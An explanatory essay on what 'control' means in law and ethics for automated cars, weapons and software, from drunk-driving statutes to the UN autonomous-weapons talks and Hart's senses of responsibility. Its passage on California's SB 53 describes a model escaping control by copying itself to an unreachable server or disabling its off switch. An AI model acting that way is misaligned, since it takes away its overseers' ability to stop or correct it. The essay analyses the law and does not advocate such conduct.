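Many American states punish people who are drunk while driving or in "actual physical control" of a vehicle. Despite the word "actual", such control usually depends on what a person could do. Florida's standard jury instruction requires the defendant to have been in or on the vehicle with the capability to operate it, whether or not they were operating it. A drunk person in the driver's seat of a car that is steering itself would probably meet that description if the pedals and wheel still worked, but a drunk passenger in a driverless taxi without a steering wheel would not.

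Courts disagree about how far to take the idea. In *State v. Smelter* (1984), a Washington appeals court found actual physical control although the defendant's car had run out of petrol at the side of a motorway. No input from the driver could have moved it, so the car would have failed Kalman's test. The court gave more weight to the authority the defendant had exerted over the car in getting it there. In *Atkinson v. State* (1993), Maryland's highest court overturned the conviction of a man found asleep in the driving seat of a parked vehicle with the engine off, reasoning that the legislature had not meant to punish people who use a car only as shelter.

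A power test makes sense for this offence because the police want to intervene before a drunk person drives off. It would make less sense as a test of who caused a crash, because someone can have the power to operate a car without affecting where it goes.

The road traffic conventions also first treated control as a power, requiring drivers to be able to control their vehicles. The 1968 Vienna Convention also requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, who must have it "under control" in all circumstances, so as to exercise proper care and perform any manoeuvre required. The amendment that Smith analyses, which took effect in 2016, accommodated automated systems but kept the requirement for a driver.

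A further amendment, Article 34 *bis*, took effect in July 2022. It "deems" the requirement for a driver to be satisfied while a vehicle is using an automated driving system that complies with the relevant technical rules and with domestic law on its operation. This applies only within the territory of the country whose law allows it. The states wrote an exception, which seems more honest than stretching "able to control" to cover a distant engineer. The amendment calls what the automated system does "dynamic control" and defines it in much the same way as J3016 defines the dynamic driving task, although SAE had advised people to avoid the word "control".

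Employment law relies on a right to control. An employer must generally pay for harm that its employees negligently cause in the course of their work, and courts have traditionally identified employees by asking whether the employer has the right to direct how they work, even if it never does. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) covers principals who control, or have "the right to control", the manner and means of an agent's work.

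The British case *Mersey Docks and Harbour Board v Coggins & Griffith* (1946) shows how specific the right to control has to be. A harbour board hired out a crane and its driver to a firm of stevedores, and the driver injured someone. The contract called him the stevedores' servant, but they could tell him only what to lift and where to put it, not how to work the crane. He testified that he took orders from nobody. The House of Lords held that the board was still his employer and had to pay. A passenger in an automated taxi is in much the same position as the stevedores, choosing the destination but not how the car drives.

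The *Restatement* treats computer programs, including software agents, as instruments of the people who use them. A program cannot be an employee, because an agent in law has to be a person. For the same reason, it cannot be an independent contractor, a status that often protects the hirer from liability. A company whose software books the wrong flight therefore cannot use that defence, though it may have others.

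International criminal law applies a power test to military commanders. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, makes them responsible for crimes by forces under their "effective command and control" in certain conditions. The crimes must result from the commander's failure to exercise control properly. The commander must also have known about the crimes, or be someone who should have known in the circumstances at the time, and have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within their power to prevent them, repress them or refer them for investigation. (For civilian superiors, the knowledge requirement is stricter.)

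In the *Čelebići* appeal (2001), judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia defined effective control as the material ability to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes. Rank is evidence of this ability but does not prove it. A general whose orders nobody obeys lacks effective control, and a militia leader may have it without holding any official post.

Article 28 is hard to apply to weapons that select their own targets. It covers crimes that forces commit, but a weapon has no criminal intent, so it cannot commit a crime, and it cannot be punished. If a soldier deliberately sends such a weapon into a village, the commander may be responsible for failing to stop or punish the soldier. If the weapon attacks the village because of a fault that nobody foresaw, there may be no crime for the commander to be responsible for, even if the commander could have switched the weapon off.

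"Effective control" has another meaning in disputes about whether a state is responsible for the acts of an armed group abroad, where the power to control is not enough. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels. To hold it responsible for their violations of humanitarian law, the court required proof that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the violations occurred. In the *Tadić* appeal (1999), the Yugoslavia tribunal considered this test too strict for organised military groups. It required only "overall control", meaning that the state helps to coordinate or plan the group's military activity as well as paying for it, but need not order each operation.

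The International Court of Justice kept its stricter test in the *Bosnian Genocide* case (2007). It accepted that overall control might be suitable for deciding whether a conflict is international, but considered it too broad for deciding whether a state is responsible for particular acts. This distinction seems right to the extent that the two questions differ, but the stricter test lets a state give an armed group a great deal of support without being held responsible for what the group does.

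The disagreement between the "overall control" and "effective control" tests resembles the one over whether "meaningful human control" of weapons has to cover each attack. A carmaker that designs, trains and updates a fleet has something like overall control of the fleet, but not effective control of how one car responds to one lorry. Neither test applies to machines, but a lawyer who borrows the phrase "effective control" for them should say whether it means a commander's ability to intervene or a state's actual direction of an operation.

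### Control assigned by definition

The European Union's new rules on defective products, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), go further than any power test. They require manufacturers to compensate people for injury or damage caused by defective products, including software. The injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

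Under Article 4(5), a product is within the "manufacturer's control" when the manufacturer adds a component to it, updates it or modifies it, or allows somebody else to do so. The manufacturer also has control whenever it "has the ability to supply software updates or upgrades", even if it never supplies any. A carmaker that can send new software to a car therefore has control of it under this definition, although no one at the company can see the road ahead or operate the brakes.

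This definition matters because it limits the manufacturer's defences. Ordinarily, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. Article 11(2) removes that defence if the defect is due to any of the following, as long as it is within the manufacturer's control:

- a related digital service, meaning one that the product needs in order to perform one of its functions
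- software, including updates and upgrades
- a lack of the updates needed to keep the product safe
- a substantial modification of the product

If a 2028 update makes a car first sold in January 2027 worse at recognising stationary lorries, and the car hits one, the manufacturer can't escape liability by showing that the original software was good. This defence also fails if there was no update but a newly discovered security flaw had made the old software unsafe by 2028, provided that an update was necessary to keep the car safe and the manufacturer could have supplied it. According to the recitals, which explain the Directive's aims, the Directive does not itself oblige manufacturers to issue updates, and manufacturers should not be liable when an owner fails to install one.

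The definition affects two other rules. Courts deciding whether a product was defective must consider the moment it went on the market or, if the manufacturer kept control, the moment it left that control. A manufacturer can also defend itself by proving that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect when the product went on the market "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control" (Article 11(1)(e)). The wording is a little ambiguous, but the most sensible reading is that a manufacturer who can still update a car has to keep up with what researchers learn about it.

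The driver's mistakes would not reduce what the manufacturer owes to the person in the lorry. Under Article 13, a court may reduce the manufacturer's liability for the injured person's own fault, but not because a third party's act or omission contributed to the damage. The injured person would still have to show that the car was defective, and a manufacturer that had clearly warned that its Level 2 system might miss stationary vehicles could argue that it was not defective.

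The new rules apply to products that go on the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. A May 2026 correction on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, changed this date from 9 December, so products launched on the 9th are covered. Older cars stay under the previous directive, even if they later receive new software, unless someone modifies them so substantially that the law treats them as new products.

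The definition also matters to companies that supply AI software. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change it at any time, so the model plainly remains within its control. If customers download a copy, the company may be able to publish a better version but not make anyone install it. For paid downloads, this could raise the question of how much ability to supply an update is enough to count as control. The Directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

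Control has a different meaning in EU privacy law, where the General Data Protection Regulation defines the "controller" of personal data as whoever, alone or with others, "determines the purposes and means" of processing it. Controllers carry most of the regulation's duties, such as having a lawful basis for the processing and answering people who ask for their data. In the *Wirtschaftsakademie* case (2018), the EU's Court of Justice held that an education company with a Facebook fan page was a joint controller of the data that Facebook collected from the page's visitors, even though the company received only anonymous statistics. The company had helped to determine why and how Facebook processed the data by setting up the page and choosing the kinds of visitor it wanted to know about.

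A taxi company that decides to record passengers in its automated cars would likewise be a controller of the recordings, even if another company stored them. This status doesn't depend on whether the company steers the cars. The manufacturer might have a car within its "control" under the product rules but have no say over the recordings. When a contract calls a company "the controller", it therefore helps to check what the company controls.

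California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025), uses "control" without defining it. The law applies to developers of the most computationally demanding AI models. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, including the model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage such risks. All developers covered by the law must report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days. Such incidents include "loss of control" of a model that causes death or bodily injury.

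The three legal tests lead to different readings of that phrase, and the one that defines control as the power to stop or correct the model fits best. Under that reading, a model that copies itself to a server its developer cannot reach has evaded control, and so perhaps has one that disables its own off switch. If control instead meant actually directing what the model does, almost any software agent that works alone overnight would be outside its user's control, which can't be what the legislature meant. A purely formal definition would be of little use, because a developer could remain the "controller" on paper while the model ignored every command.

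The words "developer or user" are harder to interpret. Suppose someone downloads a model and removes its safeguards, and the model does exactly what they ask. The developer can no longer correct the model, but the user can. A lawyer could argue either that the model has evaded its developer's control or that the user took it out of the developer's control and the model evaded nothing. SB 53 doesn't settle the question. The answer could determine whether a disaster the user intended falls under this part of the definition or has to qualify under another, such as expert-level help with chemical or biological weapons.

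## What kind of control do ethicists require, and must it be exercised at the time?

The European Union defines manufacturers as having "control" of products they can update, but fitting a definition isn't enough to make someone deserve blame. Ethicists usually start from two conditions for moral responsibility, which go back at least to Aristotle, who excused people for some of what they did under force or in ignorance. Under the control condition, people are morally responsible only for things over which they had the right kind of control. Under the knowledge condition, they must also have understood, or been in a position to understand, what they were doing and what might come of it.

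The driver on the motorway may have a better excuse under the knowledge condition than under the control condition. The brake pedal worked, but the driver believed that the car would slow down by itself. Whether this belief is an excuse depends on how the driver came to hold it. The belief was fairly reasonable if the manual contained no warning about stationary vehicles and the car had always braked for traffic before. It looks more like negligence if the manual contained a warning and the driver threw it away unread.

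Philosophers disagree about the driver who threw the manual away. Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen have argued that people are to blame for acting in ignorance only if the ignorance results from something they knew was wrong, such as skipping a manual they knew they ought to read. Carelessness is rarely that deliberate, so this view excuses a lot of it. George Sher thinks that people can be to blame for what they failed to realise, even if they never chose to stay ignorant. The law is often closer to Sher's view. Under the Rome Statute, for example, commanders can be responsible for their forces' crimes if they should have known about them.

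### Could the driver have done otherwise?

In 1969 the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt published a counterexample to the intuitive idea that people control what they do only if they could have done something else. In it, a man called Black wants Jones to do a certain thing and has some means of forcing him. Black would rather not interfere, so he waits to see what Jones will decide and will step in only if Jones shows signs of deciding against it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, and Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, but Black had no effect on what happened, so it is hard to see how Black's presence could excuse Jones.

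The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza set this kind of example, now known as a Frankfurt case, in a driving school's car with dual controls. The learner steers right. If she had shown any sign of going another way, the instructor would have taken over and made the car go right, but he doesn't need to. The learner lacks what Fischer and Ravizza call "regulative control", the power to bring about either of two outcomes. She still has "guidance control", because the car goes right as a result of her own steering. They argue that moral responsibility requires only guidance control.

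Some critics reply that Jones did have an alternative, since he could have shown the sign that would have brought Black in. Fischer calls this a "flicker of freedom" and doubts that anything so slight could make Jones responsible. David Widerker and Robert Kane raised a harder problem about how Black can tell what Jones will decide. If the early sign guarantees the decision, then the decision is already determined, and people who think determinism rules out responsibility will deny that Jones is responsible. If the sign does not guarantee it, Jones could still have decided otherwise. Frankfurt's defenders have answered with more elaborate cases, and the dispute continues. Frankfurt's argument has still persuaded many philosophers, especially compatibilists, who hold that people can be responsible even if earlier causes determine everything they do.

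Despite Frankfurt cases, it still matters that the driver had only two seconds. The lack of time largely explains why the car hit the lorry, whereas Black's plan plays no part in explaining what Jones did. Failing to brake is also an omission. In Fischer and Ravizza's example of an omission, a man sees a child drowning and decides not to bother swimming out. Unknown to him, sharks would have stopped him from reaching the child. Fischer and Ravizza think he may be to blame for not trying, but is not responsible for failing to save the child. Similarly, suppose a driver sees the lorry and can't be bothered to brake, not knowing that the brakes have just failed. That driver is to blame for not trying to stop, but not for failing to stop.

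### What guidance control requires

Fischer and Ravizza's theory is about the "mechanism" behind an action, meaning the process that led the person to act, such as deliberation, habit or compulsion. Guidance control requires that the mechanism respond to reasons and be the person's own.

To meet the standard for responding to reasons, the mechanism must regularly recognise good reasons for acting differently, including moral ones, in a pattern that makes sense. But it need only act on such a reason in some possible situation. Fischer and Ravizza made this second requirement lenient so that weak-willed people could be held responsible. A driver who types a message at the wheel, knowing why that is dangerous, would have put the phone down if a police car had pulled alongside. This is enough to show that the driver's mechanism can respond to reasons. A driver having a seizure would not have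 responded to the police car or to any other reason to stop.

The lenient half of the theory may be too lenient. Alfred Mele, another American philosopher, imagines a man with agoraphobia so severe that he would leave his house only if it were on fire. Because he would act on that one reason, the theory seems to make him responsible for staying indoors at all other times. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, instead use agoraphobia as an example of lacking guidance control. Their agoraphobic man sees why he should go out and help a person in the street, but his phobia makes it extremely difficult. They seem right about him, but then the theory has to require that a person would act on more than one reason, and it is unclear how many would be enough.

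To own a mechanism, people must have "taken responsibility" for it. They must see that their choices affect the world and that others may fairly react to them for those choices, and they must base these beliefs appropriately on evidence. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example, someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin, because they chose to rely on chance. Victims of brainwashing may respond to reasons well enough, but they can deny that the mechanism is theirs.

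### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this theory to machines by treating an automated system as part of the mechanism through which people act. They do so because putting a person in the loop does little to guarantee control. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop and helps cause the outcome, but may have no idea whether pressing it is right. Their account of meaningful human control has two necessary conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

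Tracking replaces responsiveness to reasons. The system must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow the idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief counts as knowledge only if it would have been different had the facts been different. They illustrate it with software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. The software did well, but it was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures, and it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Testing for tracking therefore means finding out what the system would do in situations it hasn't met, which good past results can't show by themselves.

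Tracing replaces ownership and requires at least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That same person must also understand, or be able to understand, that others may fairly hold them to account for those effects. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving, where a driver too drunk to control the car is still to blame because responsibility traces back to the decision to drink.

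In the motorway crash, the relevant moral reason is that people in stationary vehicles should not get hurt. The car by itself fails to track this reason, because it would have kept its speed whether or not the lorry was there. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count human operators as part of the system. A car that fails to respond to stationary vehicles might still track the reason when combined with a driver who watches for them, though the car and driver together did not do so on the day of the crash.

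The crash also shows how tracing can fail even when everyone means well. Suppose the engineers knew that the sensors often missed stationary vehicles but thought the driver would be responsible for anything the car hit, and the driver accepted that responsibility but thought the car would brake. Neither would meet the condition, because tracing requires the same person to know the system's limits and accept responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers who know a weapon's limits and commanders who accept responsibility for using it. They call the result a responsibility gap, a harm for which someone seems to deserve blame although nobody meets the conditions for it.

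Small changes to the story give different results:

| The car and the people involved | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| The car misses stationary vehicles, the driver trusts it and the engineers rely on the driver | Fails | Fails |
| The same car has a driver who knows its weakness, accepts responsibility and watches the road | Met when there is time to brake | Met |
| The same car and watchful driver meet a lorry just beyond a crest | Fails for this lorry | Met |
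| The car brakes reliably for everything, but nobody who understands it accepts responsibility for it | Met | Fails |

Both conditions leave a lot open. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask for "sufficient" responsiveness and expect people to set a threshold for each use, so the theory does not settle whether drivers took over often enough in the simulator experiment on silent failures. Tracing may also be too easy to satisfy, because as they word it, one conscientious engineer could meet the condition for a million cars whose drivers understood nothing about them. Elsewhere they say tracing requires people who are able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes. That is a better standard, but an engineer at a desk can do little about a particular lorry.

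They advise designers to test whether drivers can do the job that remains to them, and say authorities may need to introduce new training and licences. Designers should also let users check a system before relying on it, as pilots must before a flight. When a vehicle can't cope with cyclists, a city could give it a separate lane, which would improve tracking without changing the vehicle.

A system under meaningful human control can still do terrible things. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that a weapon can't comply with the laws of war and uses it in an unlawful attack for military advantage. The weapon responds to the commander's reasons, even though they are bad, and the commander understands the weapon and their own role. This meets both conditions for meaningful human control, so the commander is plainly to blame.

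### Whose reasons, and control of what?

That example depends on an ambiguity in the word "reason". A motivating reason is whatever moves a person to act. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action, whether or not the person has noticed it. A driver who is late for a meeting has a motivating reason to hold 30 metres per second, but the lorry in the lane is a normative reason to brake. A car that tracked only the driver's motives would not brake. The commander's weapon passes the tracking test only because it tracks motives.

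Critics of the theory argue that it should be about normative reasons, because the older theories of responsibility are. People with a severe addiction respond very well to their cravings, but their control seems impaired because they can't respond to the good reasons for stopping.

But if tracking is about normative reasons, it may not show who is responsible. Some supporters of the theory have reasoned that a driver is fully responsible for what a vehicle does if the vehicle fully responds to the driver's intentions. Normative reasons, however, can be shared. The lorry gives the driver, the engineer and the regulator the same reason to want the car to brake. According to classical utilitarianism, which judges actions by how much happiness they produce, all moral reasons are shared. A car that brakes for the lorry is then tracking everybody's reasons, so its braking doesn't show that the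 driver in particular is responsible. The most promising reply is to let tracing alone determine who is responsible, and to use tracking only to judge whether the system responds properly to its circumstances. That seems sensible, though it relies more heavily on tracing, a condition that a single engineer might satisfy.

Each word of "meaningful human control" has several possible meanings too:

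- "Meaningful" can describe the human, as when a hospital lets only trained staff override software that reads X-rays. It can describe the control, which is worth little without time and information. It can also describe what is at stake, if the worry is that machines will decide what makes a good film or a good job candidate.
- "Human" can refer to the designer, the operator, the government or the person whom the system affects. A cyclist who used to catch drivers' eyes at junctions loses some control when software does the driving. The word could even describe a style of control, which a machine might imitate.
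- "Control" can be over the data that engineers train a system on, over its inputs or outputs, or over where people may use it at all.

A manufacturer could therefore claim that the motorway car was under "meaningful human control" because its engineers chose the training data carefully, and a safety campaigner could deny it because the driver had two seconds to react. The person in the lorry, whom the car affected most, had no control over it in any of these senses.

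### Must someone be able to intervene?

Most of the dispute over timing concerns weapons. Some scholars, including Peter Asaro and Mary Ellen O'Connell, hold that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Others put more weight on being able to stop an attack that has begun. Both demands have some basis in the laws of war. Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, for example, requires people to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. It is hard to see how anyone could do that with a weapon that accepts no further commands.

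Mark Roorda, a scholar of military law, argues that commanders can keep enough control by following proper targeting procedures, such as NATO's, before they launch. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that a controller need not be close to the effects in space or time, but they doubt that commanders can always understand what they are launching. Before using such a weapon, a commander would have to consider its accuracy, the civilians nearby, whether it can comply with the law in that place, whether the enemy could hack it, whether someone could switch it off quickly, and how well trained its operators are. Requiring commanders to consider all this doesn't make them able to do it.

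Nathan Wood (2026), of Hamburg University of Technology, makes the fullest case for prior control. He argues that people can keep meaningful control of systems that nobody can guide or override after launch. In his first example, someone who sets an office thermostat to 72°F (22°C) controls the temperature, although the thermostat makes all the adjustments. Soldiers also use many weapons that they can't direct after release, such as long-range artillery, anti-tank mines and "fire-and-forget" missiles, which guide themselves to the target. If control had to be exercised at the time, all of these would be morally suspect, along with missile defences that have to react too fast for a person to take part. Wood thinks this would turn a principle about control into a disguised ban.

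In Wood's account, users exercise prior control by limiting the weapon's range, its explosive power and how long it stays active. They also choose where and when to launch it, which sensors must agree before it fires, and which markings it must never fire on. For example, an anti-tank weapon might be able to distinguish tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. Using it near a building site would probably be wrong. In farming country, a commander might launch it only at night, when enemy tanks are out and farmers are not. Wood adopts a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. He thinks control belongs in the policy loop, provided that the users are competent and know the weapon's limits.

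Wood also rejects part of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory, because people control thermostats and rifles even though neither can track moral reasons. He points out that someone who fires blindly into the air still controls the gun, though in a grossly negligent way. This objection is fair against anyone who expects a weapon to weigh moral reasons by itself. It is weaker against a theory that counts the user as part of the system, because a careful user can supply the reasons by choosing where and when to shoot.

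Wood's best point may be that a person in the loop can approve every strike and still have hardly any control. Military software increasingly recommends targets for a person to approve, and that person may trust the software more than their own judgement and approve whatever it suggests. Wood calls systems used in this way "will-offloading", and contrasts them with "will-extending" systems, which carry out what a person has already decided. By this standard, an officer who carefully plans the launch of a weapon that cannot be recalled could have more control than one who clicks "approve" fifty times a day.

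### When something unforeseen happens

Wood tests his view on a more advanced thermostat, one that senses how warm its owner feels and learns from experience. The owner can change the settings only early in the morning. One day the owner wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room, even though a visiting colleague has a medical condition that makes cold rooms dangerous. Wood says the thermostat is still under meaningful human control. The owner had a duty to think of the colleague but failed to, perhaps out of forgetfulness.

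This verdict is convincing, but the case is easy because the owner could have foreseen the problem. Suppose instead that the colleague turns up unannounced at noon. The owner did nothing wrong in the morning and can't change the temperature now. Or suppose a commander launches the anti-tank weapon over farmland at night, after checking that no farmers are about. An hour later a river bursts its banks, farmers rush out on bulldozers to build a barrier, and the weapon destroys one of the bulldozers.

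Wood would probably say that the commander kept control of the weapon and was unlucky. He compares such cases with throwing a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing. Soldiers control the grenade, he argues, even though civilians might be inside, because people control what they set in motion and never fully control the outcome. If control required more than that, hardly anyone would control anything. But Wood also says that control requires users to be able to reasonably foresee what the system will bring about, and the flood case doesn't obviously meet that condition. He could answer that the commander foresaw a small risk of hitting a bulldozer, even if not the way it would happen.

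In the engineers' sense, a thermostat has a feedback loop, but its owner at noon does not, because the owner can no longer act on what they learn. The commander is in the same position after launch. Prior control can deal with any disturbance that somebody anticipated, but it can deal with an unanticipated one only if the weapon happens to respond well by itself. A commander watching by video, with a working link to the weapon, could have seen the farmers and called off the attack.

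How much this matters depends on how long the weapon is out of reach. If civilian vehicles turn up in an area at random times, once every ten hours on average, the chance that one arrives during a missile's 30-second flight is less than 0.1%. For a weapon that searches the area for two hours, it is about 18%. Wood accepts that longer delays call for more precautions and recommends narrow limits on time and place. Even so, the comparison with fire-and-forget missiles supports his position much better for weapons that strike within seconds than for ones that wait for a target.

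He rules out systems that go on learning in the field, because his argument assumes that people have ultimate control over the program. That exclusion is sensible, but the advanced thermostat also learns while in use. If its learning only improves its estimate of how warm the owner feels, the owner can still predict roughly what it will do. A weapon that changed how it identifies tanks would be much harder to predict.

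So Wood is right that a person can be answerable for an attack without being able to stop it. The decision to launch was the commander's own, and it responded to reasons, which is enough for guidance control over the launch. It does not follow that the commander controlled what happened to the farmer, or deserves blame for it. (Whether bad luck should affect blame is a separate dispute, about "moral luck".) It also does not follow that the commander needs no way to intervene. If a radio link would have been cheap and safe, the real mistake may have been somebody's decision, before the launch, to leave it out.

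### The wording in the UN weapons talks

Diplomats have argued about the same question for years, mostly over which words to use. Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the demand for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks in 2013, when the group called on the UK government to regulate autonomous weapons. Wood reports that international bodies later replaced the phrase with "context-appropriate human judgement and control", probably because some states had come to see the original as too political. The US Defense Department prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

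The word "context-appropriate" did not specify when people must exercise control. The main talks took place in a Group of Governmental Experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and incendiary bombs. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the group's chair asked delegates whether the new term acknowledged that people could sometimes exercise control indirectly, for instance before a system selects its target. Wood argues something very similar.

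The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* (December 2025) leaned towards accepting control exercised in advance, which is the form taken by most of its measures for ensuring human judgement and control. It covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention, even if a person has set the target parameters beforehand. Under the draft, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. They should also ensure that a weapon can't significantly change its own mission without human intervention, including through machine learning in real time, and place the weapons under a responsible chain of command in which a human assesses the legal obligations.

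Only one measure deals directly with stopping a weapon in use. Under that measure, states should ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Because of the "or", a weapon that nobody can deactivate would satisfy the measure if it switched itself off after an hour. The anti-tank weapon in the flood could have had such a timer and still hit the bulldozer. A separate provision prohibits using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the laws of war require. It might rule out a launch when floods are likely, but not one before an unforeseeable flood.

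Campaigners tried to strengthen the text. In January, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) objected to the removal of a requirement that a weapon's effects be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to the people responsible for using it. By July the draft again included similar wording, now applied to how the weapons operate, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), which urged states to keep it. In March, Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) still used "meaningful human control" and called users' understanding of how a system functions a key part of it. The campaigners were asking for half of the philosophers' tracing condition, though they did not use that term.

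By September the argument had narrowed to where the word "human" should go. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement of 1 September, Bonnie Docherty urged states to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control". The experts adopted their final report by consensus three days later. A UN transcript records Türkiye's delegation referring to the report's mentions of "control and human judgment", where "human" describes only the judgment. A Korean magazine article, 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), also reported that wording on human control had been dropped.

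The difference matters because, if the control need not be human, a state could argue that a weapon's own software provides it, as the engineers' use of the word would allow. Türkiye's delegation also stated its understanding that the report does not require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Few people had asked for that much control, and a person can have the power to stop an attack without steering the weapon throughout.

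The talks ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without settling the matter. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains that decisions under the Convention require consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. The states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to making it binding. For now, "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is draft wording, and no state has a treaty duty to ensure it.

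### Shutdown in Microsoft's draft code

Shutdown is more central to the draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct that Microsoft published for its own models in September 2026. The code requires models to accept shutdown and ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, whereas under the UN's December draft a timer could replace a person's power to deactivate a weapon. Microsoft had not yet used its draft in training, and it intends a revised version to guide development from 2027.

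The code also relies on prior control, since a model must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. The two kinds of control cover different failures. Suppose a company's software agent starts buying plane tickets to the wrong city. If the company has set a spending limit, the agent should stop when it reaches the limit, even if nobody is watching. If an employee notices the mistake after the second ticket, they can shut the agent down before it buys a third. But shutting it down won't refund the first two tickets, and an employee who doesn't know which city the meeting is in won't know to do it.

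## In what senses can someone be responsible for what a machine does?

In 1967 the British legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart published a short story about a drunken sea captain to show how many things "responsible" can mean. As captain, he was responsible for the safety of everyone on board. He was drunk throughout his last voyage and was responsible for the loss of the ship. Some people thought he was insane, but doctors considered him responsible for his actions. He insisted that exceptional winter storms were responsible, but a criminal court found him responsible for his negligence and a civil court for the loss of life and property. He was also morally responsible for many deaths.

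Karin Boxer, in a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*, matches each use of the word to one of Hart's four senses:

- Role responsibility means the duties that come with a position, such as the captain's duty to keep his passengers safe.
- Causal responsibility means having been a cause of something. The captain had it, and so might the storms.
- Liability responsibility means being open to a sanction. Hart included moral blame here, though lawyers usually keep "liability" for legal sanctions.
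- Capacity responsibility means having the mental abilities that make blame appropriate, such as understanding, reasoning and self-control. The doctors thought the captain had these.

Hart used "role" loosely. If two friends on a climbing trip agree that one will look after the food and the other the maps, each has a role responsibility. But a soldier ordered to pick up one piece of litter has a duty that few people would call "a responsibility", perhaps because it is so simple and brief. Watching the road for a whole journey is a responsibility in this sense, but pressing "accept" once on a dashboard screen probably isn't.

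Hart also noticed that the tense of the verb can show which sense is meant. If the person is still alive, "she was responsible for the crash" usually means that she caused it, and "she is responsible for the crash" means that she is liable or to blame. Tense is a useful but unreliable clue. If a newspaper reported that the motorway driver "was responsible" for hitting the lorry, Hart's rule would make this only a causal claim, but many readers would take it as an accusation.

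### Actor A is responsible for occurrence O

Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, adapt Hart's senses of responsibility to machines. They start from the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O" and ask what can fill each part. The actor can be an AI-based system, an individual human or an institution, such as a company or a regulator. The occurrence can be a decision, an action, an omission or a consequence. They mark a machine's decisions, actions and omissions with an asterisk to distinguish, for example, a car's failure to brake from its driver's.

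Their framework has four senses of "is responsible for": causal responsibility, role responsibility, legal liability and moral responsibility. They drop capacity as a separate sense because they assume the people involved have it. They also divide moral responsibility into attributability and accountability, following the American philosopher Gary Watson. An occurrence is attributable to its authors, and people are accountable for it if they deserve resentment, blame or a demand for an apology.

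| Sense | When A is responsible for O |
|---|---|
| Causal | A was a cause of O |
| Role | A's role includes a task, a legal duty or a moral duty concerning O |
| Criminal liability | A did what the offence forbids, with the intention, knowledge or recklessness that it requires |
| Civil liability, in negligence | A owed the victim a duty of care and breached it, and the breach caused harm that the duty was meant to cover |
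| Moral attributability | A was a cause of O, could practically have chosen not to be, and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences |
| Moral accountability | O is attributable to A, and A fell short of a moral duty or of the care and respect that people generally expect |

The two legal rows are simplified, and leave out strict liability offences and liability for defective products.

Porter and colleagues also offer four criteria for judging whether someone should have a role responsibility at all. The role should be clear, suit the circumstances, be achievable with the person's abilities and support, and not conflict with the person's other duties. They consider it unrealistic to expect someone to take over an automated vehicle instantly. The motorway driver had a clear role, but before blaming the driver for failing in it, one should ask whether a typical person could have done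 it.

Hart, Tony Honoré and Richard Wright developed the test for causes in legal theory. It defines a cause as a necessary element of a set of conditions that together are sufficient for the outcome. Four conditions were together enough to produce the motorway crash: a lorry standing in the lane, a car travelling at a steady 30 metres per second, software that failed to detect the lorry, and a driver who braked too late. Each was a cause, because the other three would not have been enough without it.

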